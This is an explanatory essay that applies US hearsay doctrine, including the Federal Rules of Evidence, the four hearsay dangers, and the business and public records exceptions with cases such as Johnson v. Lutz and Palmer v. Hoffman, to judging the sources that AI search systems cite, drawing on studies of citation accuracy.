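# Hearsay rules in court and standards for the evidence that AI systems cite

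## What hearsay is and what it means for an AI system to cite a source

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current court hearing that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts in the United States generally exclude such statements, with many exceptions for statements whose circumstances suggest that they are reliable. An AI system that answers a question and links to a web page is much like a witness who repeats someone else's words, because it passes on a claim from a person whom the reader cannot question. Rules of evidence do not bind an AI system outside court, but the reasoning behind them might still apply to the extent that the two situations are alike.

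### The definition in the Federal Rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence have governed proceedings in US federal courts since 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the current definition of hearsay in Rule 801. Under Rule 801(a), a statement is anything that a person says, writes or does in order to assert something. Pointing at a suspect in a line-up is therefore a statement, and so is an article on a website. Rule 801(b) calls the person who made the statement the "declarant". Under Rule 801(c), a statement is hearsay if it is one that "the declarant does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing" and a party offers it to prove "the truth of the matter asserted". The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) has since ordered an amendment to Rule 801, effective December 1, 2026, but it concerns only earlier inconsistent statements by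 a witness who testifies.

Suppose a court must decide whether Tom was in town on Friday, and a witness testifies, "Susan told me Tom was in town." This is hearsay because Susan, the declarant, spoke outside the hearing and the party who called the witness is using her words to prove that Tom was there. Rule 802 excludes the testimony unless a federal statute, the evidence rules themselves or another Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. The witness may be honest, and counsel can ask what Susan said and how clearly she said it, but only Susan knows whether she saw Tom, saw a man of his height, or heard it from a neighbour.

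In a different dispute, the court has to decide why Tom's brother cancelled a flight on Friday. The brother testifies, "Susan told me Tom was in town." The words are the same, but this use is not hearsay, because his lawyer offers them to explain his decision, and they explain it equally well if Susan was mistaken. The Advisory Committee that drafted the rules says in its notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), that where a statement matters only because someone made it, its truth is not in issue. The committee cites a suit between a car dealer and General Motors, in which customers' letters of complaint served as evidence of why the dealer had lost its franchise. For that purpose it did not matter whether the complaints were fair.

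The same distinction applies to AI citations. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked a commercial model, in a prompt dated August 8, 2026, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, confirmed the claim and cited paypal.com, but Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1. If the model had written only that an article on PayPal's site names Chriss as chief executive, it would have been correct. Instead, it used the article to prove who ran the company in August, which is the hearsay use, and its answer was wrong. People who ask such a question usually want to know who runs PayPal, so most citations in AI answers are presumably hearsay uses.

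### Admissibility, weight and the likelihood ratio

Courts distinguish the admissibility of evidence from its weight. Evidence is admissible if the fact-finder (the jury, or a judge sitting alone) may consider it. The weight of admitted evidence is how much it should change the fact-finder's mind.

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Under Rule 104(a), the judge may consider almost anything in deciding admissibility, because the evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to that decision. Rule 103(d) requires the judge, as far as practicable, to keep the jury from learning of inadmissible evidence by any means. Rule 104(e) preserves each party's right to show the jury why a piece of admitted evidence deserves more or less belief. A jury that hears Susan's statement under a hearsay exception is free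 to disbelieve it. Judges do not normally exclude a statement merely because they doubt it; the Advisory Committee quotes a scholar who called such a ruling "altogether atypical, extraordinary". When evidence is admissible for only one purpose, as with the brother's flight, Rule 105 requires the judge, on request, to tell the jury so. Other countries have different rules. Swedish courts, for example, admit nearly everything and rely on weighing it instead.

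Rule 401 connects both questions to probability. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. The likelihood ratio puts a number on that tendency. It is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the statement if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the fact-finder gave the claim beforehand (the prior odds) by this ratio yields the odds afterwards (the posterior odds):

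posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Say the fact-finder starts at odds of 1 to 4 that Tom was in town, a probability of 20%. Say also that Susan would have reported seeing him with probability 0.6 if he was there and 0.1 if he was not. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

likelihood ratio = 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6  
posterior odds = 1/4 × 6 = 6/4, a probability of 60%

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so such evidence is irrelevant under Rule 401. The further the ratio is from 1, the more weight the evidence has. Juries do not calculate this way, and nobody could measure the 0.1 precisely. The formula is useful mainly for seeing how an objection affects the ratio. The four hearsay dangers (faulty perception, faulty memory, unclear wording and insincerity) matter because each makes Susan more likely to say Tom was in town when he was somewhere else. If the witness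 sometimes invents Susan's remark, regardless of where Tom was, the ratio for the witness's report is closer to 1 than the ratio for Susan's own statement.

### How an AI system arrives at a citation

A language model, the program that writes an AI system's answers, can produce text from its training alone, but it needs a search tool to cite current web pages. The developer guides of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe broadly the same sequence for this.

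1. **Searching.** The model determines from the question whether a search is needed, and writes one or more queries. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, its model Claude searches for information that is recent or liable to change, and answers directly on settled matters such as basic mathematics.
2. **Selecting passages.** Search software finds candidate pages and hands some of the text to the model. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research environment built to imitate commercial systems, has a typical arrangement: software splits documents into passages, ranks them, scores the best candidates a second time against the query, and gives only the top ones to the model. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude also writes code that discards irrelevant results before they reach it. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it.
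3. **Writing the answer.** The model combines the passages, and whatever it retains from training, into prose.
4. **Attaching links or quotations.** In Google's worked example, on the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament, the answer has two sentences, one linked to Al Jazeera and the other to UEFA. Anthropic's citations carry the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text.

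The last two steps can overlap. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, separate systems that produce each citation along with its sentence from systems that finish a draft and then add or check citations. Even a model that does everything in one pass may in effect answer first and look for a source afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by copying four words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited and rerunning the question. In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, citing an article on Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available to it. Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions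 based on Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model was small and openly available, so the rates may not hold for leading commercial systems, but a link beside a sentence is still weak evidence that the sentence came from the linked page.

Citing sources involves three decisions that matter for comparing AI citation with the evidence rules: which sources to use, how to weight them against one another and against what the model retains from training, and how to present them to the reader. A system can do well at one and badly at another. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations by ten models. They judged that 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question, and that 30.6% distorted the source. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misreported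 the ones it chose (42.3%), while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misreported fewer (12.3%). Another language model did the grading, though it agreed closely with human annotators on samples, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The exact percentages matter less here than the finding that models good at choosing sources were not necessarily good at reporting them.

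Weighting is harder to observe, because an answer doesn't show how much each passage counted. Walters and colleagues came close to isolating it. They put a footballer's up-to-date Wikipedia page directly in the prompt, so the models didn't have to choose a source, and asked them to check an outdated claim about the player's club. Two models accepted the old claim in at most one case out of 50. A third, smaller model, qwen3-8b, gave the correct evidence too little weight and still accepted the claim in 8 cases out of 49.

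### The comparison of roles

With the steps laid out, the parts of a trial can be matched to the parts of an AI answer.

| In court | In AI citation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Declarant | Author of the source | Makes the original statement |
| Witness | AI system | Repeats the statement |
| Judge ruling on admissibility | The system's selection step | Settles which statements get through |
| Fact-finder | Reader | Decides what to believe |

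"Source" here means a document or post together with whoever stands behind it. Sometimes nobody stands behind it in the ordinary way. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited four AI search engines and found that AI had generated about 16% of the sources they cited. Rule 801(b) requires the declarant to be a person, so such a page may have no declarant. Whether a court would treat machine output as hearsay is a separate legal question.

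The selection step resembles a judge less closely than the table suggests. Some of the filtering does work like a rule of admissibility, because developers who use Anthropic's or OpenAI's search tool can list websites that the system may draw from or must ignore. But a pipeline like *SAGEO Arena* mostly ranks passages, and a score for how well a passage fits a query is closer to relevance under Rule 401 than to a finding that the passage is trustworthy. It is also unclear where the filtering takes place. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between providers, which they take as a sign that search infrastructure matters more than the individual model. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) describes selection, writing and the display of citations as platform decisions that outsiders often cannot inspect.

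The AI system both filters statements and repeats them, while a trial gives those jobs to different people. When a judge excludes evidence, Rule 103 lets the party offering it put its substance on the record so that a higher court can review the ruling. Readers of an AI answer usually don't see what the system passed over, although OpenAI lets developers retrieve the full list of pages consulted, which is often longer than the answer's list of citations.

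An AI answer also differs from a trial in having no opposing party. Much of the Federal Rules depends on such a party to object to hearsay, demand the rest of a document that the other side has quoted in part (Rule 106), or attack the credibility of an absent declarant (Rule 806). Nobody does this for an AI answer unless the reader takes it on or the system's designers build it in. An AI system also takes no oath and faces no penalty for perjury, though the Advisory Committee thought the oath "perhaps less effective than in an earlier time".

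A jury has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has heard, whereas a reader can remain 60% confident in a claim, ask again next week, or act in a way that allows for error. This weakens the case for excluding doubtful statements outright, since a reader who does not have to decide can give them little weight. An AI system must still leave most of what it finds out of a short answer, so it needs some filter whatever the theory.

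The last difference favours the reader, who can open the link, while a juror who hears about Susan's remark cannot send for a recording of it. Seo and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, observe that users rarely check cited pages, so readers may seldom use this advantage. A reader who does open the page can test the witness, here the AI system, by checking whether the source supports the sentence attributed to it, a property known as citation support. The reader still cannot question the declarant. Someone who followed the PayPal link would have found an article on the company's own site naming Chriss, and would have needed to notice that it was out of date.

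## Why courts distrust statements whose maker cannot be questioned

The main argument for excluding hearsay is that courts cannot test it the way they test ordinary testimony. The classic statements of this argument are the Advisory Committee's introductory note to the hearsay rules, law professor Edmund Morgan's 1948 article "Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept", and a short 1974 comment by Laurence Tribe of Harvard.

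1. A statement is a good guide to what happened only if its maker perceived the event correctly, remembered it correctly, described it clearly and meant to tell the truth.
2. Courts use the oath, the witness's presence in the courtroom and cross-examination (questioning by the opposing side) to encourage all this and to expose failures.
3. The maker of an out-of-court statement faces none of these tests.
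4. Jurors do not allow enough for the missing tests.
5. Verdicts are therefore more accurate if jurors never hear the statement.

The claims about jurors and about accuracy are the most disputed, and psychologists have tested some of them.

### The four hearsay dangers

Morgan (1937) argued in *The Hearsay Rule* that a definition of hearsay should start from the rule's purpose, including the dangers in testimony that it is meant to limit. The committee's note lists perception, memory and "narration" (the witness's choice of words), and treats sincerity as an aspect of those three. Tribe counts insincerity separately, which is more convenient because a lie and an honest mistake call for different questions. Susan's remark that Tom was in town on Friday could mislead in all four ways.

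| Danger | How the remark could mislead | What a lawyer could ask Susan |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty perception | She saw a man of Tom's build across the street | Did you see his face? |
| Faulty memory | She saw Tom on Thursday | What else did you do that day? |
| Unclear wording | She meant only that Tom had no trips planned that week | Did you see him yourself? |
| Insincerity | Tom needs an alibi and she is covering for him | How do you know Tom? |

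*Triangulating Hearsay* (Tribe, 1974) arranges these dangers on a triangle. One lower corner stands for what the declarant said or did, the top corner for what she believed, and the other lower corner for the fact in dispute. A listener who infers Susan's belief from her words assumes that she spoke clearly and sincerely. Inferring Tom's whereabouts from that belief also requires assuming that she remembered and perceived correctly. When Tom's brother uses her words only to explain why he cancelled a flight, nobody needs to know what she believed, so the hearsay dangers do not arise.

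The triangle also applies to conduct. In 1971 James Schlesinger, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test in Alaska. Someone might offer the trip as evidence that the test was safe, but Tribe points out that this inference still depends on Schlesinger's beliefs. He was apparently trying to calm public fears, so the trip may not have reflected what he thought. He may also have forgotten or misread the safety data.

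Tribe also considers the objection that a strict behaviourist could ignore the declarant's beliefs and ask only how often statements of a given type turn out to be true. An AI system that scored websites by their past accuracy would do this. Tribe replies that this frequency may depend on the speakers' eyesight, honesty and use of language, so information about those things would still improve the estimate. A newspaper may be right 95% of the time and still be a poor source for an event that its reporter did not see.

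The same four dangers apply to a cited web page. Suppose an AI system cites a travel blog for the claim that a town museum is free on Sundays. The blogger may have visited on a special open day (faulty perception), or written the post weeks later and confused two museums (faulty memory). "Free" may cover only the permanent collection (unclear wording), and the museum may have paid for a flattering post (insincerity). Asking the blogger a few questions would probably clear up the honest mistakes, but the reader has only the text to go on.

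The PayPal article that named a former chief executive fits this list less well, because its author was presumably right at the time. The closest hearsay danger is unclear wording, which a lawyer in court would address by asking the author what date the statement referred to.

Sevier (2015) explains in *Testing Tribe's Triangle* that hearsay doubles the dangers. Both the witness and the declarant can go wrong, and the lawyers can cross-examine only the witness. If each of the four dangers independently has a 10% chance of spoiling a statement, the chance that Susan's remark escapes them all is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the witness who repeats it faces the same four dangers, the chance that nothing goes wrong at either stage is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. These figures are invented, and a claim can be true even when something has gone wrong, but they show why an extra step matters. An AI system is also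 an extra step, since it can misread the blog or paraphrase it badly.

### Oath, presence and cross-examination

The oath is the least important of the three courtroom tests. An out-of-court statement remains hearsay even if its maker swore to it. According to the committee's notes, as reprinted by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, only one of the many common-law exceptions required an oath, the one for testimony from an earlier proceeding.

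The committee gives several reasons for wanting witnesses to testify in person. The solemnity of the occasion and the risk of public disgrace may make a witness more careful, and it may be harder to lie about people to their faces. Judges have also traditionally believed that a witness's manner and expression give useful clues to honesty.

The evidence for that last belief is poor. The philosopher Graham, in *Deception detection research*, concludes that communication research has refuted the common theory that liars give themselves away through visible signs. The best-known figures come from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who in 2006 combined studies with 24,483 participants judging whether other people were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They called 47% of lies deceptive, but also 39% of true statements. The likelihood ratio of an impression that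 someone is lying is therefore:

0.47 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.2

A juror who thinks a witness is as likely to be lying as not, and then gets the impression that the witness is lying, should raise the probability of a lie only to about 55%. Many of the lies in lie-detection studies had little at stake, and the people telling them did not face a hostile lawyer, so jurors might do somewhat better in court. Even so, a reader probably loses little by not being able to watch the author of a web page. Testifying in person may still make witnesses more careful, whether or not anyone can spot their lies.

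The committee considers cross-examination the central test. It quotes the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called it "beyond doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The committee itself is more cautious. It speaks of "the belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes errors of perception, memory and narration, and it cites no measurements. Cross-examination could plausibly expose honest mistakes, because Susan can say how far away she was standing and what she meant by "in town", but it seems less likely to expose lies, since a determined liar can answer the follow-up questions with more lies.

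Readers have no ready way to cross-examine whoever wrote a page that an AI system cites. They can question the AI system, but it is like a witness repeating what a blogger wrote, so questioning it does not test the blogger. They can still check whether the page answers the questions they would have asked, such as when a visit took place and whether the blogger was there. A page that gives these details is easier to assess than one that makes the same claim without them.

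### Whether jurors give hearsay too much weight

Missing tests would do no harm if jurors discounted the statement by the right amount. The accuracy argument therefore depends on jurors overvaluing hearsay. Several experiments have compared how mock jurors (participants who judge an invented case) respond to hearsay and to other evidence.

Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos (1991) varied both the hearsay and the strength of the other evidence in a criminal case. The other evidence influenced verdicts, but the hearsay had no significant effect. In a simulated theft trial, Peter Miene, Roger Park and Eugene Borgida (1992) found that mock jurors gave hearsay less weight than eyewitness testimony. Margaret Bull Kovera, Park and Steven Penrod (1992) made the comparison more realistic by using witnesses who had seen an event and others who had heard about it from them. Mock jurors were more sceptical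 of the second-hand accounts.

Sevier studied why people discount hearsay. In one study, mock jurors considering a hypothetical criminal case discounted faulty evidence equally whether the witness in court or the absent declarant had one of the weaknesses on Tribe's triangle. In another, participants discounted hearsay without any prompting from cross-examination, and they discounted it more with each additional person the statement had passed through. Sevier concludes that the accuracy argument for the hearsay rule may not hold up under empirical testing.

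These results count against the view that jurors accept hearsay uncritically, but part of the argument still holds. Participants can take a declarant's bad eyesight into account only if the study materials reveal it, and in a real trial, cross-examining the declarant may be the only way to reveal it. Without that, jurors can still apply a general discount to second-hand evidence, as Sevier's participants did, but they cannot tell which statements deserve a larger one. The general discount may also be too large or too small, which only an experiment with a known correct weight could determine.

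Even if jurors do overvalue hearsay, exclusion has a cost, because it is equivalent to treating the statement's likelihood ratio as 1. Suppose that the ratio for Susan's remark, after allowing for every danger, is 3. Jurors who never hear it end up with odds that are too low by a factor of 3. Jurors who hear it and treat the ratio as 6 end up with odds that are too high by a factor of 2, which is the smaller error. Exclusion gives the more accurate odds only if they would treat the ratio as more than 9, the square of its true value:

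exclusion is more accurate when: jurors' ratio > (true ratio)²

This holds for any true ratio above 1. For a nearly worthless statement with a true ratio of 1.1, the threshold is 1.21, so exclusion often helps, but only slightly. The calculation also assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad. Most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which is a reason to use a lower threshold for excluding doubtful prosecution evidence in criminal trials.

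The committee conceded much of this. It wrote that much evidence not given under the three ideal conditions "may be inherently superior to much that is". For example, a note that Susan made on Friday evening could easily be better evidence than her sworn testimony three years later. The committee added that it would be "clear folly" to always exclude such evidence when the only alternative is no evidence at all. It kept the general rule with its many exceptions, but acknowledged the criticism that this approach "fails to screen good from bad hearsay realistically".

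Readers of AI answers may also trust a claim more than its source deserves, and they may be less able to judge this than mock jurors. A witness who says "Susan told me" makes it obvious that the information is second-hand, whereas an AI answer often paraphrases the claim and adds a small link, which gives the reader less of a cue to discount it. The arithmetic about excluding hearsay also applies here, so dropping the travel blog from an answer makes the reader's beliefs more accurate only if the reader would have greatly overvalued it or the system replaces it with a better source.

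### Better evidence and the right to face an accuser

One defence of the hearsay rule that does not depend on jurors' mistakes is that it pushes parties to produce the best evidence they can get. If a party cannot have someone else repeat Susan's remark in court, it has a reason to find Susan and bring her to testify. The committee thought parties would have some incentive to do this even without the rule, because a live witness is more impressive than a repeated remark, and the opponent could also call Susan for questioning.

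*The Mystery of the Available Declarant* summarises the legal scholar Eleanor Swift's more direct proposal for getting better evidence. Courts would admit hearsay if the party offering it also called someone who knew the circumstances to testify to "foundation facts" about how the declarant perceived, remembered and spoke. Often only the declarant would know enough, so the party would have to call the declarant.

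This reasoning transfers well to AI citation. An AI system can often find a better source than the first matching page, such as the museum's own list of admission prices. No opponent objects if it cites the blog instead, so the pressure to find the better source has to come from the system's designers or readers. Swift's foundation facts would also take little effort to provide. A reader learns much more about the claim from "According to a blogger who visited in 2023" than from a bare link.

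Another defence of the rule is that fairness requires letting people accused of a crime face their accusers. The standard historical example is Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 treason trial, which Sevier recounts. The Crown relied on a confession by Raleigh's alleged co-conspirator, Lord Cobham, which Raleigh believed Cobham had since retracted. Cobham was imprisoned nearby, but the Crown refused to produce him. Its only live witness, a boat pilot named Dyer, testified that a man in Lisbon had told him that Cobham and Raleigh would cut the king's throat. The jury convicted Raleigh in less than fifteen minutes.

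Legal scholars believe that the framers of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution had Raleigh's trial in mind when they gave criminal defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". The Supreme Court has changed its reading of that clause over time, most sharply in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Sevier argues that procedural fairness is a better basis for the hearsay rule than accuracy, and the experiments give that view some support. Even if jurors already discount hearsay sensibly, Raleigh's complaint remains just as strong, because he wanted a chance to challenge Cobham regardless of how much weight the jury gave the confession.

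Fairness to the accused is not a concern for most AI citations, such as one for a museum's opening hours, because they accuse nobody. But when an AI system repeats an allegation against a named person, that person usually doesn't know about the conversation and has no chance to reply. The consequences are normally far smaller than a criminal conviction, and the Sixth Amendment does not apply, but the unfairness is similar in kind. A reader who discounts the allegation does not fully remove the unfairness, because it is the accused person who is treated unfairly. An AI system could reduce the problem by looking for the accused person's response and reporting it alongside the allegation.

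### Earlier statements by a witness who testifies

The 2026 amendment to Rule 801 helps show which courtroom test matters most. Suppose a driver tells the police that the traffic light was red, and later testifies that it was green. Before the amendment, Rule 801(d)(1)(A) let jurors treat the earlier statement as proof that the light was red only if the driver had made it under penalty of perjury at a formal proceeding or in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial). Otherwise they could use it only as a reason to doubt the driver's testimony, and the judge would tell them so on request.

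The amendment removes the requirement that the earlier statement be made under oath in a formal setting. Under it, jurors may use the remark to the police as proof that the light was red, if the driver testifies and can be cross-examined about it. The U.S. Supreme Court's order made the change effective on December 1, 2026, for new cases and, where just and practicable, for pending ones. U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments* cautions that scheduled changes can be delayed or withdrawn. An amendment like this takes effect unless Congress legislates otherwise, so it should now be in force.

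The drafters of the original rules had proposed the same thing half a century earlier. A House committee wanted to admit only earlier statements that were subject to cross-examination when made. A Senate committee preferred the drafters' version, partly because a witness's memory is fresher at the time of the earlier statement. Congress compromised by requiring that the earlier statement was made under penalty of perjury. This let in grand jury testimony, which the defence cannot cross-examine when it is given. According to the committee note in the package from the Supreme Court of the United States (2026), the compromise mainly helped prosecutors.

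The note's main argument is that "delayed cross-examination under oath" is enough to meet the concerns behind the hearsay rule. The driver can explain both versions, and jurors can compare them. If a witness denies having made the earlier statement, the opponent gains about as much as cross-examination could have achieved. The note also relies on jurors' ability to observe the witness's demeanour. Research on lie detection gives little reason to value that ability, but the argument from cross-examination does not depend on it. The Advisory Committee approved the amendment by 8 votes to 1.

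In Raleigh's case, the Crown kept Cobham away partly because he might retract his confession "for favour or fear". Under the amended rule, a prosecutor with that worry can call the witness anyway. If the witness retracts, the prosecutor can offer the earlier statement as proof, and the defence can question the witness about both versions. The judge can still exclude the earlier statement if unfair prejudice or confusion would substantially outweigh its value as evidence.

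The amendment suggests that questioning the declarant matters more than an oath at the time of the statement, and that the questioning can come later. Web authors sometimes face similar questioning when readers challenge an article in its comments. The author may reply, and the publisher may add a correction. This is much weaker than cross-examination because authors can ignore any question they dislike. An AI system could still give a claim more weight when its author has answered serious objections to it, and tell the reader when the author has withdrawn it.

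## Business records and documents made for routine use

Courts admit many written records without hearing from the people who made them. If Tom stayed at a hotel on Friday, the hotel's records may prove it, even if the clerk who checked him in never testifies. The clerk has probably forgotten Tom, so the entry is likely to be better evidence than the clerk's memory. Many of the sources AI systems cite are similar records, such as timetables, price lists and council minutes, but many others only look like such records.

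### The conditions of Rule 803(6)

Under the common law, a party who offered a business record once had to call everyone who had gathered, passed on or written down the information, or explain their absence. The Advisory Committee's notes, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office reprint, describe this requirement as "burdensome and crippling". Edmund Morgan, the scholar of the hearsay dangers, chaired a committee that completed a study of the problem in 1927. In 1936, Congress adopted the statute Morgan's committee had proposed, almost unchanged, for the federal courts. Rule 803(6) builds on that statute.

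Suppose the hotel's computer shows that Tom checked in at 4:10 p.m. on Friday. The business records rule, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, sets five conditions for admitting that entry.

- (A) Someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time, or supplied the information for it. The clerk typed the entry while Tom stood at the desk.
- (B) The organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity. It need not be a business or seek a profit, so a charity's records can qualify.
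- (C) Making such records was a regular practice. A memo that the manager wrote about Tom alone would fail here.
- (D) The custodian of the records or another qualified witness confirms all this, in testimony or in a written certification. The manager can do so without ever having seen Tom.
- (E) The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way the record came about, indicates a lack of trustworthiness. Proof that clerks often backdated entries might be enough.

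Condition (A) mainly guards against faulty memory. Under condition (D), lawyers question a witness about the record-keeping system instead of the event, because the manager can explain how clerks enter arrivals but not what Tom looked like. The rule also covers opinions and diagnoses, which matters mostly for medical records.

Courts used to disagree about which side had to prove the point in condition (E). *December 2014 Federal Rules Amendments* (Morgan and McInerney, 2014) explains that a 2014 amendment put the burden on the opponent. The drafters added that if a party prepared a record for a lawsuit and the record favours that party, a judge may find it untrustworthy even if the opponent introduces no evidence on the point.

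Under Rule 803(7), a missing entry can also be evidence, but only if the business regularly kept records of that kind. If the hotel records every arrival and has no entry for Tom, a party may use the gap to prove that he did not check in.

### Why routine records tend to be accurate

The committee lists four explanations that legal writers have given for the unusual reliability of business records: systematic checking, habits of precision from regular repetition, the business's experience of relying on the records, and the employee's duty to be accurate. At the hotel, the night manager compares arrivals with payments, and a clerk who has checked in thousands of guests has a settled routine. The hotel assigns rooms from the same records, so a false entry soon leaves a guest without a room. A clerk who invents arrivals risks being fired.

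These explanations are plausible, though the committee cites no error rates to support them. Reliance is probably the most important, because it exposes mistakes that a careless or dishonest employee would not report. But a record is less reliable about details the business does not rely on. The hotel needs to know that someone has taken room 12 and paid for it, but it may not much care whether the guest's real name is Tom. If the clerk typed whatever name the guest gave, the entry is good evidence that the room was occupied and weaker evidence of who occupied it.

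### *Johnson v. Lutz* and the informant without a duty

The leading case on this weakness began with a collision between a motorcycle and a truck at an intersection in New York. The motorcyclist died, and the representative of his estate sued the truck's owners. Witnesses disagreed sharply about what had happened. The owners offered a report that a policeman had filed as evidence under New York's business records statute. The trial judge excluded it, and the owners appealed on that ground alone.

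In *Johnson v. Lutz* (Hubbs, 1930), New York's highest court upheld the exclusion of a policeman's report on a collision. It held that he had not made the report in the regular course of any business, profession, occupation or calling. Writing reports is a normal part of police work, but this policeman had not seen the collision. He had written down what people at the scene told him, and nobody knew whether they had seen it or heard about it from others.

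The policeman had a duty to record the bystanders' words correctly, but the bystanders had no duty to get the facts right. An "essential link is broken", in the committee's words, when the person supplying the information is not acting in the regular course. Careful recording then proves only that somebody said something. Most courts followed Hubbs, although Wigmore disagreed, and the federal rule likewise requires both the informant and the writer to be acting in the course of the activity. A bystander's words can still be admitted under the rules for chains of statements if a separate exception covers them.

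An AI system can easily make the mistake that the court avoided. A court's website may host a complaint in which a customer accuses a builder of fraud. Courts record complaints reliably, so the page is strong evidence that the customer made the accusation and when, but it is no better evidence of fraud than the customer's own word. A system that rates sources by their web address would probably rate the accusation as reliable because it appears on the court's website. The same problem arises with customer reviews on a shop's website and with official registers that publish whatever companies file.

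### *Palmer v. Hoffman* and the report made for a lawsuit

On the night of December 25, 1940, a train struck a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts, injuring Howard Hoffman and killing his wife. Hoffman sued the railway's trustees, alleging among other things that the train had given no proper warning. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer had given a statement to a railway official and a representative of the state's utilities regulator. The engineer died before the trial, and the trustees offered his statement as a business record.

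The trial judge excluded the railway's accident report. The federal appeals court agreed in 1942, describing it as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent", and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1943. The Supreme Court reasoned that the railway had prepared the report for litigation rather than for running the railway. If such a report qualified as a business record, any company could make its own account of an accident admissible by writing one every time an accident occurred.

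Judge Charles Clark, dissenting in the appeals court, had written that if a motive to misrepresent was enough to exclude a record, there was "hardly a grocer's account book which could not be excluded on that basis". A grocer gains if the book shows that a customer owes more. The committee took this objection seriously, and observed that courts had not traditionally rejected records for being self-serving. Railways need to know why their trains hit cars, and Charles McCormick, a leading evidence scholar, thought that the accident report was routine enough to admit.

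Clark was right that self-interest can't be the whole test, but errors in the two documents have different consequences. The grocer uses the book every day to run the shop. If it understates a debt, the grocer loses money, and if it overstates one, the customer complains or shops elsewhere. An error in the engineer's statement that favoured the railway would have harmed the railway only if someone exposed it.

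Likelihood ratios make the difference clearer. Say a grocer's book would show a sale of flour with probability 0.95 if the sale took place and 0.02 if it did not. Say also that an engineer facing blame would report having blown the whistle with probability 0.95 if that was true and 0.80 if it was false. With these invented figures:

grocer's entry: 0.95 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 48  
engineer's report: 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

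The engineer may well have been telling the truth, but his report is weak evidence because he would probably have said the same thing if he weren't.

Lower courts have since drawn finer distinctions. Some admitted accident reports required by statute, because the duty to report gave them a purpose other than the later lawsuit. Courts have excluded a doctor's assessment of an injured person when the side that commissioned it offered it as evidence, and admitted one when the other side did. The committee decided that no formula would give good results in every case, so Rule 803(6) generally admits routine records and lets the opponent challenge particular ones.

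### Public records under Rule 803(8)

Rule 803(8) covers the records of public offices. The committee justifies it by assuming that officials will do their duty properly and are unlikely to remember the details without the record. The rule does not require a custodian to explain how the records are kept, but it gives the opponent the same chance to show that a record is untrustworthy. The extent to which a public record is admissible depends on its content.

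| Content of the record | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The office's own activities | A treasury's record of its payments | None specific to this type |
| Matters observed under a legal duty to report | A weather bureau's rainfall figures | Does not cover police observations in criminal cases |
| Factual findings from an authorised investigation | A mining agency's report on an explosion | Only in civil cases, or against the government in criminal ones |

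Courts disagree most about investigative findings. One federal appeals court admitted a Bureau of Mines report on the cause of a gas tank explosion, while another rejected a state fire marshal's report on the cause of a gas explosion. The committee suggests asking how soon the investigation took place, how skilled the official was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the official had the kind of motive at issue in *Palmer v. Hoffman*. Courts have generally excluded police reports except where they describe what the officer saw.

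Congress added the limit on police observations because officers and suspects are often opponents from the moment they meet. Official status is therefore not a general guarantee of reliability under the rule. A police force is impartial when it records rainfall at its station, but it may not be when it records an arrest that it has to defend.

### Whether anyone tests the process

A routine record can be wrong because the process that produced it is flawed, and questioning the clerk may never reveal the flaw. In *Beyond the Witness*, Cheng and Nunn (2019) argue that evidence law still assumes a world of individual craftsmen, where a court could question the person who built a chair that collapsed. A modern chair comes off a production line, so its safety depends on the design, the quality checks and the company's policies, and no single worker can say much about these. Cheng and Nunn think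 the business records exception recognises the importance of processes better than most rules do, but they call it a temporary fix.

In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court*, Edward Cheng says it is sensible that a shop's receipt can prove a purchase without testimony from the cashier. But the record then gets "something of a free pass", because the other side has no meaningful opportunity to test the process that produced it. That side might want to check the accounting software for bugs, or find out whether someone had calibrated a drug-testing machine. Cheng and Nunn would give parties more access to such systems before trial and let them run their own tests.

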